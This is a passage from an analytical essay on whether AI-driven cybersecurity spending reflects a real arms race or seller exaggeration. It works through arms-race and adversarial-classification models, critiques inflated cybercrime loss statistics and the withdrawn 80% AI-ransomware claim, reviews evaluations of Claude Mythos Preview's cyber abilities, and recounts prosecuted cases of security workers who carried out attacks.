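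Defenders may also have to pay for more computing. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that they may be unable to afford the best AI for everything they own, while an attacker can choose one part to target. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* reports AISI's estimates that one long simulated attack cost roughly $85 with a leading closed model and $1.19 with the cheapest open-weight model. At $85 a run, testing 10,000 systems once would cost a defender $850,000, while an attacker could try 100 of them for $8,500. At $1.19, the defender's bill would fall to $11,900. The attacker would still pay a hundredth as much, but many more organisations could afford the testing.

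The work of installing repairs is harder to reduce, because thousands of separate organisations have to do it. A published repair also shows attackers where the flaw was. Schneier and colleagues note that researchers have used AI to reproduce hundreds of flaws quickly from public information, so customers can no longer count on having time to update. The most exposed organisations are those that *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls trailing-edge, which spent little on security because they assumed that nobody would bother to attack them. Cheaper attacks make that assumption unsafe. A repair from a software maker with early access to a frontier model can therefore protect customers who update quickly while putting slower ones at greater risk.

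## The view that escalation comes from the contest itself

Spending on protection can keep growing even if no company makes the threat worse and no seller exaggerates it. Each side sees what the other has and decides it needs a little more, which gives the other side the same reason to add to its own. Economists and political scientists call this an arms race. On this view, spending can rise even though the fraudster, the bank and the firm that sells the bank its fraud filter may all be acting sensibly.

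### Richardson's equations

The best-known mathematical version comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and pacifist who wanted to understand how countries arm themselves for war. Let x and y be the arms spending of two countries. Richardson supposed that they change over time as follows:

dx/dt = ky − mx + g

dy/dt = lx − ny + h

In the first equation, k measures how strongly the first country reacts to the second country's arms, and m measures how strongly the cost of its own arms restrains it. *Lewis F Richardson*, an article from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, calls these two opposing forces the threat and the burden. The constant g is a standing grievance or ambition that would make the country arm even against an unarmed neighbour. The letters l, n and h are the corresponding constants for the second country.

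The race settles if the product of the two burdens, mn, exceeds the product of the two reactions, kl. The first country then ends up spending (ng + kh)/(mn − kl). Suppose that m and n are both 1 and that each country would spend 10 if it ignored the other. If k and l are both 0.5, each ends up spending 20, half of it in response to the other's arms. If they are both 0.9, each spends 100, and if they are both 1.1, spending grows without limit.

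A race that settles can therefore still be very expensive. If the same arithmetic applied to security products, sales could level off and look normal at ten times what they would have been without the reaction.

PRIO reports some evidence that models of this kind describe military spending in India and Pakistan. The models fit crime less naturally, because two hostile countries may each arm out of fear, but a fraudster buys AI tools to make money and may give up if a bank becomes too hard to rob. Richardson also left out deliberate calculation. He described the equations as showing what people would do if they did not stop to think, and professional criminals presumably do stop to think.

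### A contest between two investors

In *The Adversarial Discount*, the economist James Bono lets both sides calculate. An attacker chooses a level of AI investment, a, and a defender chooses a level d, each weighing the benefit against the cost. The probability of a breach is

q = q₀h(a) / [q₀h(a) + (1 − q₀)(1 + δ(a)·d·s)]

Here q₀ is the probability of a breach before either side uses AI. The strength of the attack, h(a), starts at 1 and rises with the attacker's AI. The effectiveness of each unit of defensive AI, δ(a), falls as the attacker's AI improves. The last term, s, is the amount of useful information available to the defender's tools.

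AI thus makes attacks stronger, whether or not the target has AI of its own, and makes any AI the target does have less effective. For example, a fraudster can use a model to work out which transfers a bank's filter lets through. Bono calls this loss of effectiveness the adversarial discount.

For illustration, suppose attackers breach a firm half the time, so q₀ = 0.5, and let h(a) = √(1 + a) and δ(a)·s = 1/(1 + 0.2a). One unit of attacking AI then makes attacks 41% stronger and defensive AI 17% less effective.

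| Defensive AI (d) | Breach probability, attacker without AI | Breach probability, attacker with one unit of AI | Attacker's gain, in percentage points | Ratio of marginal effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 58.6% | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 33.3% | 43.5% | 10.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 25.0% | 34.7% | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 16.7% | 24.6% | 7.9 | 3.3 |

With one unit of defence, the attacker's AI raises the chance of a breach by about 10 percentage points. Stronger attacks account for 8 of those points and weaker defences for the other 2.

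The last column holds what Bono calls the arms race ratio. It divides the harm done by a small addition to the attacker's AI by the good done by a small addition to the defender's. When the attacker has not yet invested anything, it is

R = α(1 + δ₀s·d)/(δ₀s) + βd

where δ₀ is the starting value of δ, α is the rate at which AI first strengthens attacks, and β is the rate at which it first weakens defences. The example has α = 0.5, δ₀s = 1 and β = 0.2, so R = 0.5 + 0.7d. The ratio passes 1 at d ≈ 0.71. Beyond that point, a little more AI helps the attacker more than it helps the defender.

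Defence still works, since each added unit lowers the breach probability at any given level of attack, as both middle columns of the table show. Most of the rise in the ratio comes from diminishing returns to defence rather than from the adversarial discount. Even if attackers could not weaken defences at all (β = 0), the ratio would still pass 1 at d = 1, because each added unit of defence does less good than the one before. The units are levels of deployment, not dollars, so if a unit cost the attacker ten times as much as the defender, a ratio of 2 would be comfortable for the defender.

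### When defence invites attack

The attacker's gain, the column that matters most for escalation, rises from 8.6 to 10.2 points when the firm acquires its first unit of defence, because the attacker now has something to weaken. It then falls, because the firm becomes so hard to breach that even a better attack seldom succeeds. Bono finds the same pattern in the attacker's best response when the discount is moderate. As defence increases, the attacker first invests more, then less. Attackers soon find AI unprofitable if the discount is mild, but if it is steep, they keep investing heavily even against a strong defence, and both sides end up in an expensive stalemate.

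Whether defence initially raises the attacker's return depends on how exposed the target was, though Bono writes as if it always does. If the firm in the example starts with a 20% chance of a breach instead of 50%, one unit of AI gains the attacker 6.1 points when the firm has no defensive AI and 5.1 points when it has one unit, so defence discourages the attacker from the start. The provocation Bono describes therefore seems to be mainly a danger for targets that were already easy to breach.

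Bono uses the same mechanism to explain how the AI arms race began. Attackers once had to pay a large fixed cost before they could use AI at all. Suppose this cost was equivalent to 9 percentage points of success for the attacker in the table. Paying it to attack a firm without defensive AI would not have been worthwhile, because the gain is only 8.6 points. It would have been worthwhile against a firm with one unit of defensive AI, where the gain is more than 9 points, so defensive AI would have made the first AI attacks profitable.

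Bono asserts that such a threshold existed but does not derive it or offer data on early attacks. The formula also implies that the effect must reverse at some higher level of defence, as it does in the table, where using AI is no longer profitable against a firm with four units. Bono treats the episode as over. Open models and rented attack tools have brought the fixed cost close to zero, so attackers will use AI whatever defenders do, even if a bank switches off its own AI filter.

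### Whether the race settles

For Bono's race to settle, AI must strengthen attacks at a diminishing rate and must not erode defences faster than the formula 1/(1 + βa) allows. If defences erode faster, there can be several resting points. If there is only one and both sides adjust gradually, they reach it wherever they start. Bono's simulations also converged over a wide range of values for the discount and for the two sides' stakes.

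The proof that there is only one resting point appears to have a gap. Bono inserts the defender's best response into the attacker's payoff and then finds the attacker's best choice. That method fits an attacker who moves first and foresees the response, but in Bono's game each side takes the other's investment as given. The result may well be true, but it is safer to treat it as an assumption until someone supplies a better proof.

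If Bono is right, a firm that delays buying protection suffers more breaches in the meantime but ends up in the same position as one that bought early. That supports some of the urgency in the open letter of August 2026, but not the idea that a late defender can never catch up.

The resting point can move, however. How much AI strengthens attacks, α, depends on progress in frontier AI, which Bono takes as given. Each new generation of models may raise α and set off another round of spending. To a buyer, this would look like endless escalation, even though the contest would settle each time until new models restarted it. This makes it hard to separate the view that nobody is to blame from the view that the labs create the threat.

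### Linking signals across systems

A large company has many ways in, including email, laptops, cloud accounts and payment systems. Bono's main result concerns what happens as their number, N, grows. Under what Bono calls full dilution, a company has a fixed capacity for examining warnings and divides it equally, so each of ten systems gets a tenth. The variable γ measures how well the company links its signals. At 0, the people who watch email learn nothing from the people who watch payments. At 1, a warning in one system helps fully in all of them. Before either side has invested, the ratio is

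R₀ = αN / (δ₀s × [1 + γ(N − 1)])

With the same values as before and ten systems, the ratio is 5 if the company links nothing and 0.5 if it links everything, the same as if it had only one system to defend. The company can keep up with the attacker without perfect linking, since the ratio falls to 1 when γ is about 0.44.

An attack that crosses several systems leaves a trace in each. A login from an unusual place, a new mail-forwarding rule and a large download may each look harmless, but an analyst who sees all three will suspect a theft.

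The attacker's large lead in the unlinked case depends on the dilution assumption. If a company could expand its capacity in step with its systems, perhaps by automating the work, the ratio would be 0.5 even without linking. Bono's model also leaves out the cost of linking and the possibility of false positives. In practice, analysts who link more data may find more thefts, but they will also find more coincidences.

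Attackers can also adapt when a defender links its signals. An attack on a single system leaves nothing to link, so Bono expects some attackers to switch from complicated campaigns to simpler, less powerful ones once the linking is good enough. A government pursuing a valuable target would probably simplify its methods and continue. Linking also does little against an attacker who gets in through a compromised supplier until the attacker starts using that access.

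### Too much private defence, too little shared defence

Bono also predicts that companies will buy too much protection for themselves and contribute too little to shared protection. Bono bases this prediction on the model's logic and standard economics, and acknowledges that it is not derived from a game with many defenders.

The excess arises because attackers choose the target with the highest expected takings. Suppose an attack on firm A has a 30% chance of yielding $100,000, and an attack on firm B has a 35% chance of yielding $80,000. The attacker expects $30,000 from A and $28,000 from B, and so chooses A. Firm A then pays $10,000 for protection that lowers the chance of a successful attack to 25%. The attacker now expects only $25,000 from A and turns to B, which also pays $10,000 and lowers its own chance to 30%. An attack on B is now worth $24,000, so the attacker returns to A.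 Together, the two firms have spent $20,000 to reduce the expected loss by $5,000, although each purchase seemed worthwhile to the firm that made it.

The attacker ends up with less, so Bono's description of this as a zero-sum game is too strong even here. If lower takings lead some attackers to quit, companies may spend too little on private protection, as Shavell showed with burglars. How readily real attackers switch targets is a question for research on displacement.

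The shortage concerns signals from different organisations. One bank may see only a single odd transfer from a campaign that a hundred banks would recognise if they pooled their data. Bono calls this shared detection a public good, meaning that many can use it at once and it is hard to exclude those who do not pay. Most of the benefit of contributing data goes to other organisations, so each one contributes less than would be best for everyone.

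But a company can withhold shared detection from people who do not pay, and large security firms already make money this way. They combine warnings from all their customers and sell the results as part of a product. A market can therefore supply a good deal of shared detection. The drawback is that the seller with the most customers has the most data, which improves its product and attracts even more customers.

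Bono works for one of these sellers, Microsoft. His staff profile, *James Bono*, describes him as a researcher in the company's Security division whose work includes "demand and the market for security products". Microsoft processes more than 100 trillion signals a day, according to Strazdina's *Microsoft Digital Defense Report 2025*. In *MDTI is Converging into Microsoft Sentinel and Defender XDR*, Browning (2025) announced that the company would build the threat intelligence it draws from such signals into two of its security products. Petri's *Microsoft Integrates Threat Intelligence into Defender XDR and Sentinel* reports that customers would get the final phase of this integration from 1 August at no additional cost. Customers still have to buy the products, and Microsoft lists its Defender Suite at $12 per user per month, or $144,000 a year for a company with 1,000 employees.

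Microsoft sells products that rely on pooled security data. Its latest annual threat report also resembles Bono's paper, calling the sharing and linking of threat intelligence "one of the highest-leverage strategic variables" that a defender controls (Microsoft, 2026). These connections are a reason to examine closely the assumptions that favour the paper's conclusion, especially full dilution and free linking. They do not make the algebra wrong, and anyone can check it. Even if shared detection is as valuable as Bono thinks, an industry body or a public agency could run it instead of a vendor.

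### Detectors that change what they detect

In fraud detection and content moderation, much of the race takes place through the data. An ordinary classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, relies on the assumption that it does not affect the process that produces its data. Spammers who adapt to the filter break that assumption. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, traces the formal statement of this problem to Dalvi and colleagues in 2004.

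Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Classification*, modeled this as a two-move game. A designer publishes a rule, and then the people it applies to change their features if they would gain more by passing than they would lose by changing. The designer should therefore choose the rule that will be most accurate after everyone has responded, even though it may fit the data available beforehand poorly.

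Suppose a platform scores new accounts from 0 to 100 and approves those that reach a cut-off. Honest accounts start at 50 or more, and spam accounts start lower. Raising a score by a point costs anyone $1, and an approved account is worth $20. With a cut-off of 50, every spam account that starts at 30 or more can pay to get in without losing money. Raising the cut-off to 70 ends the escalation at once, because no spam account can then get in at a profit. However, honest users who start between 50 and 70 then have to spend up to $20 to get in.

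This works only while faking is expensive. Suppose a language model cuts the cost of a point to 25 cents. The same $20 now buys 80 points, so the platform would need a cut-off of 130 on a scale that stops at 100. It has to find other evidence that is harder to fake, and may well have to buy it. The fall in the cost of faking creates the new demand, even if the spammers are no more numerous or determined than before.

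In practice, companies often just retrain a detector on recent data and repeat the exercise when it stops working. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, found a condition under which this settles. Their term for a prediction that changes the thing it predicts is "performative". The condition has three ingredients:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data: how far they shift when the model changes by one unit.
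- b is the smoothness of the error measure: the most that its slope can change for a given change in the data or the model.
- c is its curvature: how sharply the error grows as the model moves away from its best setting.

Repeated retraining settles if ε < c/b, because each change to the model is then smaller than the last by at least a fixed proportion. If people react so strongly to the model that ε is above c/b, retraining may never settle.

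Suppose a detector estimates the average length of fake reviews, and fraudsters respond by writing reviews of 10 words plus ε times the latest estimate. With the usual squared error, b and c are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. If ε is 0.5, the estimates are 10, 15, 17.5 and so on, approaching 20. If ε is 1.2, they are 10, 22, 36.4 and so on, growing without limit. The arithmetic is the same as in Richardson's race, with retraining in place of one country's rearmament.

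A detector that has settled is not necessarily a good one, because it is the best response only to the behaviour it has caused. A different detector might have led to behaviour that was easier to classify. Perdomo and colleagues showed that the settled model is close to the best possible one when people react weakly. Their condition is also harder to meet when attackers change their methods abruptly. A small change to a filter may have no effect for months and then lead a gang to adopt a new method, which makes ε very large at that point.

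Li goes further and describes contests with adaptive adversaries as arms races that never converge. That seems too sweeping. Li's own example is a small hobbyist forum where spammers adapt to each detection method within weeks, but whether they keep adapting presumably depends on how much they gain from it. Spammers who earn almost nothing there may stop after a round or two, while people who attack a bank have good reason to continue.

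### A race in which offence pulls ahead

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, present the most pessimistic of these models in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They argue that the attacker's advantage can compound over time. They start from the observation that a monitor that catches this year's attacks will miss next year's, so a defender needs continual spending to keep up with attackers.

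If keeping up with attackers costs C in the first year, their capability grows at a rate g, and the defender discounts future costs at a rate r, then the present value of the cost of keeping up forever is C/(r − g). With Nagaraj and Lee's illustrative values of C = 0.5 and r = 10%, this total cost is 5 if attackers never improve, 8 if they improve by 3.75% a year and 50 if they improve by 9% a year. As the growth rate approaches 10%, the total cost rises without limit.

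A bank that instead removes an AI agent's power to make irreversible payments pays for the change once, 2 in the example, however capable attackers later become. Nagaraj and Lee add that the two kinds of spending buy different things, since detection limits losses that a bank can recover from and removal rules out one kind of disaster. The difference also matters to sellers, because monitoring brings in money every year and removing a permission gives them little reason to charge a subscription.

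Many weaknesses cannot be removed completely, and Nagaraj and Lee model these with a pair of equations that they place in Richardson's family. In their model, defenders harden their systems at a steady pace, while more capable attackers find new weaknesses. If defenders start with enough protection relative to the attackers' capability, the danger shrinks towards zero. Otherwise, their protection runs out and the danger grows without limit. A delay could therefore decide the outcome, whereas in Bono's model the starting point makes no difference and a late defender can always catch up.

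The disagreement comes mostly from the assumptions. Bono's attacker pays for every unit of AI and gains less from each additional one, so it eventually stops buying more. In Nagaraj and Lee's equations, the attacker's capability grows in proportion to itself unless protection holds it back, and nobody decides whether further growth is worth the money. The equations therefore come close to assuming runaway growth.

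They also leave out improvements in defence, as they acknowledge. Their formula for the cost of detection assumes a constant cost per unit. If AI made detection 9% cheaper each year while attackers improved by 9%, the total cost would be 5, the same as if neither had changed. The compounding advantage therefore depends on assuming that AI helps attackers but never makes detection cheaper, an assumption rejected by people who expect defenders to gain ground.

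Another of their results points towards less escalation. When attackers can choose how much to invest, hardening a system reduces what they can gain from greater capability, so they build less of it. In the numerical example, the attacker's investment falls by 98% as protection rises. Monitoring has no such effect on the most serious attacks. If an attacker has a fixed amount of effort, better monitoring shifts it towards attacks the monitor cannot detect.

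Nagaraj and Lee also expect companies to spend too little on prevention, whereas Bono expects them to spend too much on private defence. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation of 200 firms that can infect one another, making every firm adopt the level of prevention that is best for the group reduces expected harm by 39%. The predictions differ because protection can either harm or help other companies. A fraud filter may send thieves to another bank, so each bank has a reason to buy more than its share. A fix that stops malicious software from spreading through a common supplier protects other banks too, so each bank has a reason to leave it to the others. One company could easily spend too much on filters and too little on shared fixes in the same budget.

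## The view that sellers exaggerate the danger

Spending on protection can also rise when buyers believe the danger has grown, even if it hasn't. On this view, much of the demand for AI security products depends on claims that buyers cannot check: how often attackers use AI, how much they steal and how well a product stops them. Sellers benefit from high estimates of all three.

Sellers can exaggerate the danger without lying. Suppose ten vendors honestly estimate how many attacks will happen next year, and their guesses vary widely. The vendors with the highest guesses will probably build the most products and advertise them the most, so buyers will mostly hear from vendors that guessed too high.

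### Why buyers cannot check

The owner of a burglar alarm can set it and hear it beep, but this does not show whether it keeps burglars out. Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, explains why better tests hardly help. An owner who pretends to be a burglar lacks a burglar's skills, and a hired burglar may be incompetent or dishonest. Even a real burglary is a poor guide to the next one, because the next burglar will look for gaps the last one missed.

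Grigg writes the benefit of a security product as

b = Cp(S + s − sS)

where C is the cost of an attack, p is its probability, S is the share of the cost that the product removes and s is the share of the probability that it removes. Suppose a break-in would cost a firm $1 million and has a 5% chance of happening in a year. A product that halves the chance and cuts the damage by a fifth is then worth $30,000 a year. If the chance is really 0.5%, the same product is worth $3,000. A vendor that persuades the firm to believe the higher figure can charge up to ten times as much.

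Firms correct such mistakes very slowly through experience. Suppose a firm faces a 10% chance of a break-in each year and thinks it equally likely that a new product halves this risk or does nothing. After a year without a break-in, the firm should raise its confidence in the product from 50% to about 51%. After ten such years it should be about 63% confident, and by then attackers will have changed their methods. Real firms learn even less, because an intruder may copy data without being noticed, and the firm may then wrongly count that year as free of break-ins.

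Security chiefs seem to have trouble telling good protection from bad. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) cites research by the consultancy Forrester in which nearly every company rated its security measures as equally effective, even though the number and cost of their incidents varied widely.

### Lemons and silver bullets

The economist George Akerlof described what happens when sellers know the quality of a product and buyers do not. His example was used cars, but the same logic could apply to fraud filters. Suppose half the filters on sale are good, cost $7,000 to make and are worth $10,000 to a bank, while the other half cost $1,000 to make and are worth $2,000. A bank that cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $6,000. The makers of good filters would lose money at that price, so they leave the market. Banks end up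 with bad filters for $2,000 or less, although they would have paid $8,000 for one they knew was good.

The security engineer Ross Anderson suggested that information security is a market for lemons. Grigg disagrees, because sellers of security do not know how well their products work either. Grigg sorts markets by who has the information:

| | Buyer knows | Buyer does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Seller knows | Ordinary goods | Lemons (used cars) |
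| Seller does not know | "Limes" (insurance, where customers know their own risks best) | Silver bullets (security) |

A silver bullet, in this sense, is a product that people present as effective without good grounds. This affects who deserves blame, because an honest seller of silver bullets may be as mistaken as the customer, while a seller of lemons is hiding something.

Grigg's evidence that sellers are ignorant is anecdotal, and the claim probably fits some products better than others. A company that runs fraud filters for hundreds of banks learns which approved payments turned out to be fraudulent. It should know far more about its filter than any one bank does, which makes this market look more like Akerlof's. Nobody has comparable records of rare attacks, such as one that shuts down a hospital.

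Grigg argues that companies buy products of unknown quality because they fear blame. A company that suffers a break-in loses money directly, but it may lose more through bad publicity, especially if competitors point to a product it failed to buy. A manager who has bought what everyone else bought can't be accused of that. Companies therefore settle on a common set of products, which they call best practices, and seldom drop one even when critics doubt it.

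Exaggeration can then increase sales even to buyers who do not believe it. If a frightening report leads most banks to buy AI monitoring, a sceptical security chief at another bank has a reason to buy it too. The same tendency to copy one another also protects buyers from fads. When one company adopts a new product, the others have to match the expense or explain why they have not, and Grigg expects them to ridicule the product if they can. A warning increases sales most when it reaches many companies at once, as the open letter of August 2026 did.

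### How one answer becomes $10 billion

Buyers also have to take on trust the estimates of what cybercrime costs a country. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) found that many of these estimates came largely from the answers of one or two people. Florêncio and Herley both worked for Microsoft's research division, so they were unlikely to be hostile to the industry.

Surveys can exaggerate total losses because researchers multiply each answer to represent the whole population. If they question 1,000 people to represent 200 million, each answer stands for 200,000 people. Suppose 19 of the 1,000 say they lost $500 each, and one claims to have lost $50,000. That one claim adds $10 billion to the estimate, while the other 19 together add $1.9 billion.

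| | Losses in the survey | National estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The 19 ordinary victims | $9,500 | $1.9 billion |
| The one large claim | $50,000 | $10 billion |
| Total | $59,500 | $11.9 billion |

If the person with the large claim added an extra zero and really lost $5,000, the true estimate is $2.9 billion. No mistake by the other 19 could offset this error. Even if they had all forgotten their losses, the estimate would have fallen by only $1.9 billion, because a reported loss can't be less than zero, though it can be exaggerated without limit.

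The US Federal Trade Commission discarded two of the almost 5,000 answers to its 2006 survey of identity theft, including one that claimed a $999,999 theft of intellectual property. Those two answers would have added $37.3 billion to the estimated losses, roughly tripling them. The agency's published totals were $47 billion in 2004, $15.6 billion in 2006 and $54 billion in 2008. These swings look more like noise than real changes in the amount of crime.

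Rare crimes are even harder to measure with surveys. If 1% of people have suffered a certain fraud and another 1% habitually make things up, half of the reported victims may be inventing their stories. One survey of 4,000 people included only about three victims of phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords. Victims may also be more likely than other people to answer a survey about crime. If they are five times as likely, the survey's estimate of how common the crime is will be about five times too high.

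The paper's title comes from surveys in which men report between three and nine times as many female partners as women report male ones. In a closed population with equal numbers of men and women, the averages must be the same, and most of the gap comes from a few men who report very large numbers. Researchers noticed the error because they could compare men's answers with women's. Estimates of cybercrime can't be checked this way because there is no matching survey of criminals.

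Sellers do not always choose the largest estimate. An AT&T executive told a US Senate committee in 2009 that cybercrime brought in about $1 trillion a year, nearly 1,800 times the $560 million that a Cisco researcher gave for losses that year. Some errors also make estimates too low, since companies have good reason to hide break-ins. Florêncio and Herley's result is therefore a better reason to ignore most loss surveys than to believe that cybercrime is small. They suggest discarding any estimate published without its median, the middle answer, which one extreme claim barely affects. In the example above, the median loss is $500 and the mean is $2,975.

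A newer American figure avoids the multiplication because it is a sum of reported losses. The Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced* (2026) puts reported cybercrime losses at more than $20 billion in 2025, 26% more than the year before. A false claim of $50,000 adds only $50,000 to such a total. But the total also rises when more victims come forward, so the 26% may overstate the growth in crime.

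### Eighty per cent of ransomware

A working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management is an example of how a weak statistic about AI can spread. In April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues wrote in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that AI was driving 80% of ransomware attacks, in which software locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, which sells software for managing cyber risk.

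The paper counted 2,811 attacks in 2023 and 2024 and attributed 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to eight named criminal groups that the researchers classified as "AI-enabled". They included every attack by those groups, whether or not AI played any part in it. The gang LockBit accounts for 815 of the attacks, so classifying that one gang as AI-enabled added 29 percentage points to the 80.83% figure.

The evidence for the labels was weak. For Akira, with 314 attacks, the paper cites a web page whose title describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which is after the period the paper covers. Without LockBit and Akira, the share falls to 41%. The paper also gives WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks, although both date from 2017 and spread by ordinary programming.

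In September 2025, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) still told security professionals that 80.83% of the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence". The security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the groups, then called the findings "almost complete nonsense", and MIT Sloan took the paper down. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reports that a note in its place promised an update. Siegel replied that the main points were that criminals' use of AI was growing, that someone should find a way to measure it and that companies could prepare. These points are reasonable and do not depend on the 80% figure. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* points out that TechRadar did not mention its own earlier article, which had repeated the figure with little scepticism.

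Beaumont's objection matters in practice because professional investigators mostly trace break-ins to stolen passwords and devices that nobody had updated. A company that believes AI is behind four in five attacks may buy an AI product when a second login check would have helped more. Such exaggeration can waste money even if total spending is about right.

### Tests of the Mythos warnings

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold Claude Mythos Preview drew similar suspicion. *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the investor Marc Andreessen asked whether the company simply lacked the computing power for a general release. *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* (Marcus) quotes a sceptic who complained that outsiders had to accept the claims without trying the model.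 This was a pure case of Grigg's problem, but it did not last long because some outsiders had access.

The UK's AI Security Institute, which has nothing to sell, tested Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model a step up from earlier ones, with the clearest gains in simulated multi-step attacks. Quinn reported that the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

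Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence in June and distinguished two skills that much of the argument had confused. One is building an exploit, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index and found Mythos roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had reported that the two models were equal because they had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

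The evidence was much less clear for the other skill, finding flaws. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws disclosed was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to search for flaws. Organisations that search far harder than before will find more flaws even with an old model.

Curl, a program that transfers data between computers, was a stricter test because its developers had already searched it for flaws with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos improved on them mainly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered. It also concluded that Mythos's abilities "aren't just 'hype'".

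Anthropic's claim of a leap was right about exploiting vulnerabilities but unproven about finding them. A buyer who heard only "a leap in hacking ability" would not have known which part was supported, and the difference affects what to buy. Better exploits make fast repair more valuable, while better discovery is a reason to pay for a new search of one's own code.

### New money or old money

Security budgets are growing slowly, which suggests that fear of AI is not creating a great deal of new demand. The research firm IANS and the recruiters Artico Search survey security chiefs about their budgets every year. *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) reports that in September 2026, about seven in ten said AI was their top priority for new spending. Yet budgets had grown by only 5%, against 4% a year earlier. *Cybersecurity Teams Hit by Lowest Budget Growth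 in Five Years* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2025) puts growth in 2024 at 8%.

For a company with a security budget of $10 million, 5% growth adds $500,000, while last year's rate of 4% would have added $400,000. Fear of AI may therefore affect how the company spends the whole $500,000, but the faster growth accounts for only $100,000 of it. Most of the effect looks like reallocation. Holmes, in *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets*, describes large companies planning to spend much more on monitoring how their employees use AI and on models that look for flaws. If Gartner is right that spending on AI security almost doubled in 2026, much of that money must have come from other security products, or from vendors relabelling what they already sold. Jones quotes a complaint that vendors are "racing to monetize the AI hype" by adding AI features.

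AI's effect could be larger than one percentage point. Growth had halved the year before and might have kept falling without the fear of AI. Engineering departments may also pay for AI security tools out of budgets that security chiefs do not control.

The rise from 4% to 5% may not be real. IANS surveyed 587 security chiefs in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Survey Sees Drop in Cybersecurity Spending Growth Rates*. In a sample of that size, a single start-up whose budget grew sixfold would add almost one percentage point to a simple average of growth rates. IANS may well exclude such outliers. Otherwise, survey answers about budgets are much more reliable than answers about losses, since every respondent has a budget and knows roughly how big it is.

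Other surveys are more favourable to sellers. BCG, a consultancy, found that more than 80% of about 300 security leaders were still raising their budgets into 2027. The difference could partly come from what was measured, because a company that adds 1% counts as raising its budget. Large retail and hospitality companies spent 0.75% of their revenue on security in 2025, up from 0.57%, according to Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets*. That share rose by almost a third, but the companies' total IT spending also grew by about a fifth, so much of the increase may have little to do with fear.

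Reallocation still matters for self-sustaining demand, because a vendor of AI monitoring gains just as much from a customer who cancels an older product as from one who finds new money. The budget figures do count against the idea that AI companies have frightened businesses into spending much more overall.

### Defenders who carried out attacks

The most damaging suspicion about a protection business is that it commits the crimes itself, and in some cases this has been proven. In December 2017 Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman pleaded guilty in a US federal court to creating Mirai, a network of hijacked cameras, routers and similar devices that could knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. Jha and White also ran Protraf Solutions, a small company selling protection against such floods. The journalist Brian Krebs, whose own site Mirai had taken down, reported that the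 pair would attack an organisation and then either demand money to stop or offer to protect it.

The second case involves people whom companies hire after an attack. Ryan Goldberg managed responses to break-ins at the security firm Sygnia. Kevin Martin and Angelo Martino worked for another firm, DigitalMint, negotiating with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims. In 2023 the three men attacked companies with ransomware from a gang called BlackCat and gave the gang 20% of the ransom money, according to the Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced* (2026). Security Affairs' *Two US cybersecurity experts sentenced in ransomware case, third awaits July ruling* lists five targets, including a doctor's office and a drone manufacturer. Only one target, a medical device company, paid. It handed over about $1.27 million after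 a demand for $10 million, which left each man with roughly $340,000.

In a second scheme, BlackCat's operators paid Martino to reveal how much his employer's clients were prepared to pay, which let the operators demand the maximum from each of five victims. Prosecutors charged Goldberg and Martin in 2025, and each was sentenced to four years in prison in April 2026. Martino was sentenced to 70 months in July, and the authorities have seized $10 million of his assets.

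Only the Mirai case resembles a company creating demand for its own product. The ransomware workers made their money from ransoms, and their crimes brought their employers no obvious benefit. They had inside knowledge, and their clients could not check what their negotiator was doing, so a victim who paid too much could not tell whether the negotiator was incompetent or corrupt.

The Mirai case also suggests why the scheme would appeal more to a tiny firm than to a large one. Suppose a company with 1% of the market secretly causes attacks that raise everyone's spending by $10 million. It gains about $100,000 in sales, and its competitors get the rest. It can do better by attacking one business and then offering that business its services, but this works for only a few customers at a time and leaves evidence linking the attack to the sales call. A large company would keep more of any general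 increase in spending, but it would risk a business worth billions and depend on hundreds of employees keeping quiet. Either company could instead warn people about attacks, which is legal and far cheaper.

These cases are poor evidence of a wider practice. BlackCat's software hit more than 1,000 victims, and the three men are known to have taken part in attacks on at most ten of them. Prosecutors charged them as individuals. DigitalMint denied any misconduct, dismissed the two employees and cooperated with the investigation. Some insiders have presumably escaped detection, but nobody has produced evidence that security companies themselves attack their customers.

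### Warnings that came true

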